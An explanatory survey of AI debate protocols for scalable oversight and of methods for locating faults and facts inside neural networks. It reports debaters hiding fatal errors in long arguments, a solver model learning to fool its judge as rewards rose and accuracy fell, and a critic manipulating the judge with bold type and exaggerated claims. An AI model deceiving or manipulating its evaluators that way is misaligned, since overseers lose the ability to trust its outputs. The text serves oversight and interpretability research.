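In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested the idea with people debating physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

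For example, a quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them, and for some numbers with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

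Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factors are hard to find. They also give a general recipe from formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and then asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and in formal logic the second counts as true. The debater can then split both assertions again in a similar way. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, exactly one of which is false. Each looks more than 99% likely to be true, although the argument certainly contains an error.

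A judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. The dishonest debater can then claim that an honest argument contains an error somewhere. Honest arguments get long partly because an expert may know the answer from experience but has to justify it in steps a layperson can follow. In the physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

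Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if checking steps at random would probably reveal a flaw. If an argument has 100 steps and one bad step ruins it, ten random checks will find that step only 10% of the time. If the argument fails only when 30 of the 100 steps are wrong, ten checks will find a bad one about 98% of the time.

The evidence for how common the problem is comes from a small set of debates. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

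One way around the problem is to make the debaters write out the whole argument so that the opponent can check every step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses such a protocol, in which the opponent can stop at any step and ask for a ruling on it. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of the argument that people can check may be far too long to write, even if the AI system's own reasoning was short.

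### A debate about probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier task. It doesn't have to find the bad step, only to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. One AI system, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, supplies the probabilities:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small initial reward that is larger, on average, when the estimator gives its answer a higher probability.
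2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which implies a new probability for the current claim. The prover wins its bet if the probability has moved in the direction it predicted, and loses if it has moved the other way.
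4. The prover chooses one subclaim to examine, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with higher stakes.
5. When the current claim is simple enough, a human judge decides it, and the prover's last bet depends on the verdict.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. For example, suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 90% and the prover bets that this is too high. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%, the prover gains 0.3 times the stake on average.

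To see why this helps with obfuscated arguments, suppose that exactly one of 100 steps is wrong and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that the conclusion is certainly false and that each step is 99% likely to be true. These statements are consistent, because exactly one step is wrong. If the prover picks a step and bets that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. Its average gain is

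0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

The opposite bet also averages zero. The estimator can therefore hold its position without finding the bad step, because the prover now has to show which probability is wrong.

### Why a true argument can lose

Now suppose that all 100 steps are correct and the prover knows it. A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities as before. Whichever step the prover chooses, the estimate is wrong by only one percentage point, although the estimator has completely denied a true conclusion.

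To limit this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the prover's argument to be stable. Let z be the true answers to the subclaims, z′ a set of answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities, and M the rule that combines answers into a conclusion. The argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer in z′ has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρ × ε.

The condition has to hold for every ε and at every split the debate might reach. If all 100 steps must be right, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to 100% doubt about the conclusion.

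In the paper's example of a stable argument, a drug works if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be faulty to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion.

Each round's stake is ρ times the previous round's, so that an honest prover can recover its earlier losses when it catches the estimator in a lie. The final round's stake is fixed at 1, so the initial reward has to be very small if ρ is large or the debate has many rounds. With d rounds of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1).

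| Argument | ρ | Rounds of splitting | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps that must all be right, split at once | 100 | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| 128 steps that must all be right, halved each round | 2 | 7 | 1/256 |
| Majority of studies, two-thirds of which agree | 4 | 1 | 1/16 |

Splitting a fragile argument into smaller stages doesn't make it robust. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, which is 128 for the argument halved seven times. That argument has 128 steps, so the protocol has no clear advantage over challenging steps at random.

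### What the theorem proves

The guarantee for an honest prover also requires that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it raises. If both conditions hold for nearly all questions, the prover is guaranteed its average reward on nearly all of them, however powerful or dishonest the estimator is.

The guarantee against a dishonest prover does not require stability. For any prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that limits the prover's average reward to

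P(correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P(correct) is how often the prover's initial answer is right and η is a margin chosen in advance. A smaller margin requires a larger estimator. A prover that is right 60% of the time can therefore earn at most about 60% of the honest reward, plus the margin.

The protocol may therefore fail to reward a correct argument that is unstable, but it does not reward wrong answers on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical claims, where every step matters, and use probabilities for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

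The theorem in the first preprint contained an error. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each subclaim instead.

Nobody knows how many real questions have stable arguments, or whether another protocol could work without them. The corrected theorem assumes that the human judge is right about the simplest claims. If people consistently make the same mistake, the protocol can reward it.

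Another difficulty is that the proof shows a good estimator exists without giving developers a way to build one. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting any probabilities that the prover could distinguish from the truth, which requires the true answers. The estimator's size in the proof also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, which rules out weighing dozens of studies at once.

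Mathematicians call the stability condition fractional block sensitivity. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the theoretical work on it in a new debate protocol.

### Early attempts at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they call the first complete experiment with prover-estimator debate. They trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to debate reading-comprehension questions, with larger models as the judge. Training failed. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the 1-billion-parameter prover hardly changed. In a sample debate between 3-billion-parameter models, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

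Guan and Hou argue that the main cause is a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what this kind of training can teach, not the size of the models. Their experiment can't separate these two explanations, because a model that can't split a claim sensibly will fail under any incentives. They also departed from the original rules by training the estimator to match the judge's answers instead of to win the debate. Their debates were short and contained no deliberately hidden errors, so they did not test whether the protocol handles obfuscation.

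A simpler form of debate has worked better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which one model solved competition mathematics problems, another criticised its solutions, and a third judged them. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Training on the correct answers reached a higher peak accuracy than training with the judge alone, and adding the critic closed about 45% of that gap.

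The critic pointed out specific mistakes, but it also tried to sway the judge with bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. In preliminary runs with no length limit on its criticism, the critic fooled the judge and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore kept the criticism short, which may also have prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors.

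## A single neural network with no given parts

A written argument at least comes divided into steps, each with a clear task. A trained neural network has layers, which count as components because each has inputs and outputs, but nobody has specified what any particular layer should do. Training adjusts the numbers in all the layers together to reduce errors in the final output, which is the only output with a right answer.

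The language models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. Each layer updates these numbers by adding the outputs of its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

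*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that investigating such a network is almost the reverse of most causal investigations. Researchers know exactly how the network computes its output, can read every internal value, and can intervene as often as they like. However, the values have no obvious meaning, and it is unclear which of them form a unit.

### A wrong output with many possible repairs

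Formal verification does not solve this problem. A verifier for neural networks takes a property, such as "never advise a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left", and searches for a counterexample, which is an input that makes the network violate the property. A counterexample proves that the network is wrong, but it doesn't show which layer to change, because the property covers only inputs and outputs, and every layer helped to compute the output.

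There may be no faulty layer to find. Suppose a network has two layers. Layer 1 multiplies the input by 2 and layer 2 multiplies the result by 3, so an input of 1 gives 6, but the specification requires 12. An engineer can fix this by changing the 2 to a 4 or the 3 to a 6. The two repaired networks give the same output for every input, so no test of their behaviour could show which repair was right.

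The engineer might prefer the change to layer 1 because it is smaller. But a network that multiplied by 6 and then by 1 would have behaved exactly like the original, and its smallest repair would be to change layer 2 from 1 to 2. The size of a repair therefore depends partly on how the network divides up its calculation.

With repair methods for real networks, the engineer chooses which layer to change. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) presents an algorithm that takes a network, a set of inputs with conditions on their outputs, and a chosen layer. It uses the old weights (the adjustable numbers) to decide which neurons are active and changes only the weights that compute their values. This makes the search a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently. The algorithm returns the smallest change of this kind that meets the conditions, or proves that no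 such change exists in that layer.

If the algorithm succeeds at several layers, the engineer has several repairs that would each work alone, just as any one of several corrections could fix some failed agent runs. A layer where the algorithm fails may still have contributed to the error.

Another method, in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), adds a small patch network and leaves the original layers unchanged. The patch can start from the input or from an intermediate layer. Starting from an intermediate layer may also repair undiscovered errors on inputs that produce similar internal values, but the patch is then no longer guaranteed to affect only inputs close to the known errors.

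Other researchers rank individual neurons by how likely they are to be faulty. *DeepFault* (2019) counts how often each neuron is active when the network is right and when it is wrong, then uses the Tarantula and Ochiai formulas to turn these counts into scores. It treats the highest-scoring neurons as the most likely to have been badly trained. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) extends the idea to chains of suspicious neurons that run from the input layer to the output layer.

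These scores are harder to interpret than scores for code. A line of code either runs or doesn't, but a neuron can take a range of values, so researchers must choose a threshold above which it counts as active. The scores also measure only correlation. If a network misreads road signs in fog, a neuron that correctly responds to fog will be active in most of the failures and may rank near the top.

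### Tracing a stored fact

Language models learn many facts in training, and some of these are wrong or become outdated. An engineer who wants to correct one without retraining the model might try to find where the model stores it and change only that part. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method for this called causal tracing. It uses three runs of the model:

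1. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The software saves all the internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the software repeats the corrupted run but puts back the saved values at one layer and one token. The remaining layers then run as normal.

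The effect of a site is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the restored run for every layer and token produces a map of where a correct internal value is enough to bring back the answer. This intervention is like those on the captioning system, except that the researchers caused the failure themselves and have a perfect record of the correct values.

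Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 values at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP contributions around this site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

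"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested its conclusion that middle MLP layers store facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as saying the Space Needle is in Paris. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But the paper also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit at one layer doesn't show that the old fact was stored there.

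### The located layer and the best layer to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined whether tracing a fact shows which layer to edit. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They also used ROME to replace the correct answer with a false one, making separate edits at nine of the model's 28 layers. The score for an edit was

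(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the false answer.

If tracing finds the right layer, an edit should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, slightly negative instead of positive. At most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in edit scores different kinds of information could explain.

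| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect only | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer only | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing which layer had been edited therefore made the tracing result for a particular fact almost useless. However, ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% may reflect the difference between the last layer and the others.

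Their further experiments partly address this objection. They tried four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and making the model more confident of it. The choice of layer now explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, but adding the tracing results still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing helped most when the edit imitated the tracing experiment by training the model to give the correct answer to a noisy prompt. All these tests used short factual prompts and models that are small by current standards.

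Newer results also support ignoring the trace. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared ways of choosing which layer to edit. On most of their datasets, one fixed layer for all facts worked almost as well as the best layer for each fact. The table shows the accuracy of edits on WikiBio, where a fixed layer did unusually badly.

| Layer chosen | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 3 12B |
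|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact, found by trying them all | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Best fixed layer for all facts | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 0.69 | 0.68 |

### Is the tracing wrong?

One possible explanation is that causal tracing doesn't reliably find where a fact is stored. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing led to layers 16, 12 and 20 for three wordings of the prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location, so an engineer's choice of layer would depend on the wording. These are only a few examples, though, and different results don't necessarily mean that tracing failed. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced a rule's formula and description mainly to layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J, and particular instances of the rule to layers 13 to 15. The model may store these forms separately.

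Hase and colleagues prefer another explanation, which is that tracing finds where information about a fact is present during a run, while editing tests where a change can alter the answer. Because each layer adds to a running total, an edit in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. If layer 16 adds 5 points to the score for "Paris", an edit that makes layer 6 add 10 points for "Rome" could change the answer even if layer 6 never held the fact.

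They acknowledge a difficulty with this explanation. Randomly swapping layers badly damages a transformer, which suggests that it matters where information enters. Meng and colleagues had relied on an earlier finding that reordering layers has little effect.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that where a fact is located and where it can be edited are different questions. The paper studies diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In one model, LLaDA, edits tended to work better in layers where the tracing effect was stronger, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect was weak. In both models, tracing agreed closely with two other ways of locating facts, so an error in tracing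 is a less likely explanation for Dream's low correlation. These correlations compare averages for whole layers, so the 0.98 doesn't contradict the results of Hase and colleagues, who compared individual facts.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that a successful edit can be misleading. They studied truthfulness in a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads. They used simple classifiers to select the 16 heads whose values best distinguished true answers from false ones. Applying a standard edit to these heads made the model's answers much more truthful and informative than applying it to 16 random heads, which seemed to confirm that the selected heads were the right location.

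They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as retraining across all the heads, but so did editing many of the random sets. Of 24 heads chosen at random, 5 were enough when edited alone. The selected heads had looked special because the researchers had used the same internal values to choose the heads and to design the standard edit.

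### Facts planted at known weights

In these experiments, nobody knew where the model had stored the information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by planting facts in known locations. They further trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, and let training on that group's details change only those weights.

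They then tested methods for making a model forget facts. They scored each method by the probability that its changes picked out a weight used to store the facts over one that wasn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while an "oracle" method that knew which weights to change scored 0.915. Yet the existing method suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle did.

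The difference mattered when the researchers later trained the models on other people's details, because the oracle's model then revealed the fewest forgotten email addresses. An engineer may therefore be able to suppress a fact from many places in a model, but may have to find where it is stored to erase it permanently. For phone and driving licence numbers, however, the best existing method was just as resistant as the oracle. The researchers had also scattered the planted facts at random over many layers, and models may not store facts that way naturally.

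### Layers that compensate for one another

Researchers can also find out what a component does by removing it and seeing what gets worse, which they call ablation. McGrath and colleagues tried this on a model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the output of one layer with its output for a different prompt, then measured how much each of the other layers contributed to the score of the word the model had originally predicted.

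Other layers partly made up for the loss. In one example, when the researchers removed the attention contribution at layer 18, attention at layer 20 contributed more. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. Across 1,209 factual prompts, these effects restored about 70% of the lost score at the middle layers. So if a layer had added 5 points to the right answer, removing it would lower the score by only about 1.5.

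This self-repair can make an important component look unimportant and can hide a fault. Suppose one layer pushes the model towards a wrong answer. If an engineer removes that layer and later layers compensate, the wrong answer remains, so the layer does not count as a cause under the but-for test, just as Suzy's throw did not.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that acted originally or the later layers that compensated after its removal, and suggest that Halpern's work on causation may help. An investigator could remove the layer while holding all later layers at their original outputs. This measures the layer's direct contribution but leaves out its effects through later layers.

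Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They calculate

self-repair = change in the final score − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

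Much of this compensation may come from something other than backups. Before a transformer calculates its final scores, it divides its list of numbers by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division enlarges the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. They also found neurons that partly cancel a head's contribution. If a head adds 1 point and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) similarly argues that compensation is the release of opposition already present in the intact model.

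Many layers also oppose each other in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of neighbouring layers in seven families of open models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for contributions in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. In five families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbours was typically between −0.3 and −0.15. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. An engineer who examines one layer's output may therefore be looking at something the next layer will partly undo. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2, the family that Meng and colleagues traced.

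Removal tests can still separate very important components from unimportant ones, because the differences are usually large, but Rushing and Nanda warn that these tests may misclassify borderline cases. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for backups by first removing the main components and then finding others whose removal now matters more than before. In 11 of 12 test cases, the results agreed with a separate measure of which components had compensated. This method also requires testing components in groups.

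### Finding parts or building them in

Fault localisation would be easier if a trained network had modules, groups of weights that each did one job and had little effect on the others. The evidence that training produces such modules is mixed. McGrath and colleagues found that removing one attention layer usually affected only a few later layers, which suggests that layers are fairly independent. But Boglioni and colleagues cite research in which the neurons linked to one memorised text were largely the same as those linked to others. Changing those neurons to remove one text could damage the other texts too.

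Researchers have therefore looked for parts that don't follow the boundaries of neurons or layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that puts all the network's weights into one long list and splits it into several lists, called parameter components, that add up to the original. For example, the weights (3, 1) could be split into (3, 0) and (0, 1), or into (2, 0) and (1, 1). Infinitely many splits are possible, so the method looks for one in which the components are simple and each input needs as few of them as possible.

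*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) argued that the original method's estimates of which components mattered were often inaccurate, and proposed a replacement. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) develops the approach further, looking for small sets of components that are necessary and sufficient for the output on each input. It treats components that meet its conditions as good candidates for the network's real mechanisms. These methods judge which components an input needs by removing some of them, so self-repair could distort their results too.

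Another approach is to train networks that are easier to separate into parts. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to zero, so each neuron has few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) measured the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could perform each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar error in predicting text. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the network did not compensate.

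*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But the ordinary pretrained model used for comparison had only 70 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the model that McGrath and colleagues studied. Sparsity also restricts what a network can learn, and the paper reports only that sparse models keep "some language modeling capability". The 16-fold figure doesn't measure this loss of capability, because it compares models that already predict text about equally well. To help explain existing models, the 2025 researchers also trained sparse models with "bridges" that translate between the sparse model's internal values and those of an ordinary model.

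Even when engineers fully understand what a circuit does, they have no contract that specifies what it should do. They have to decide that before they can call it faulty.

Developers can also decide in advance where a network will store certain information. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training. In their experiments, this barely changed accuracy on general tests, except for a difference of about 4% on one test for the larger model. The method gives the stored facts a known location but doesn't divide the model's other abilities into separate parts.
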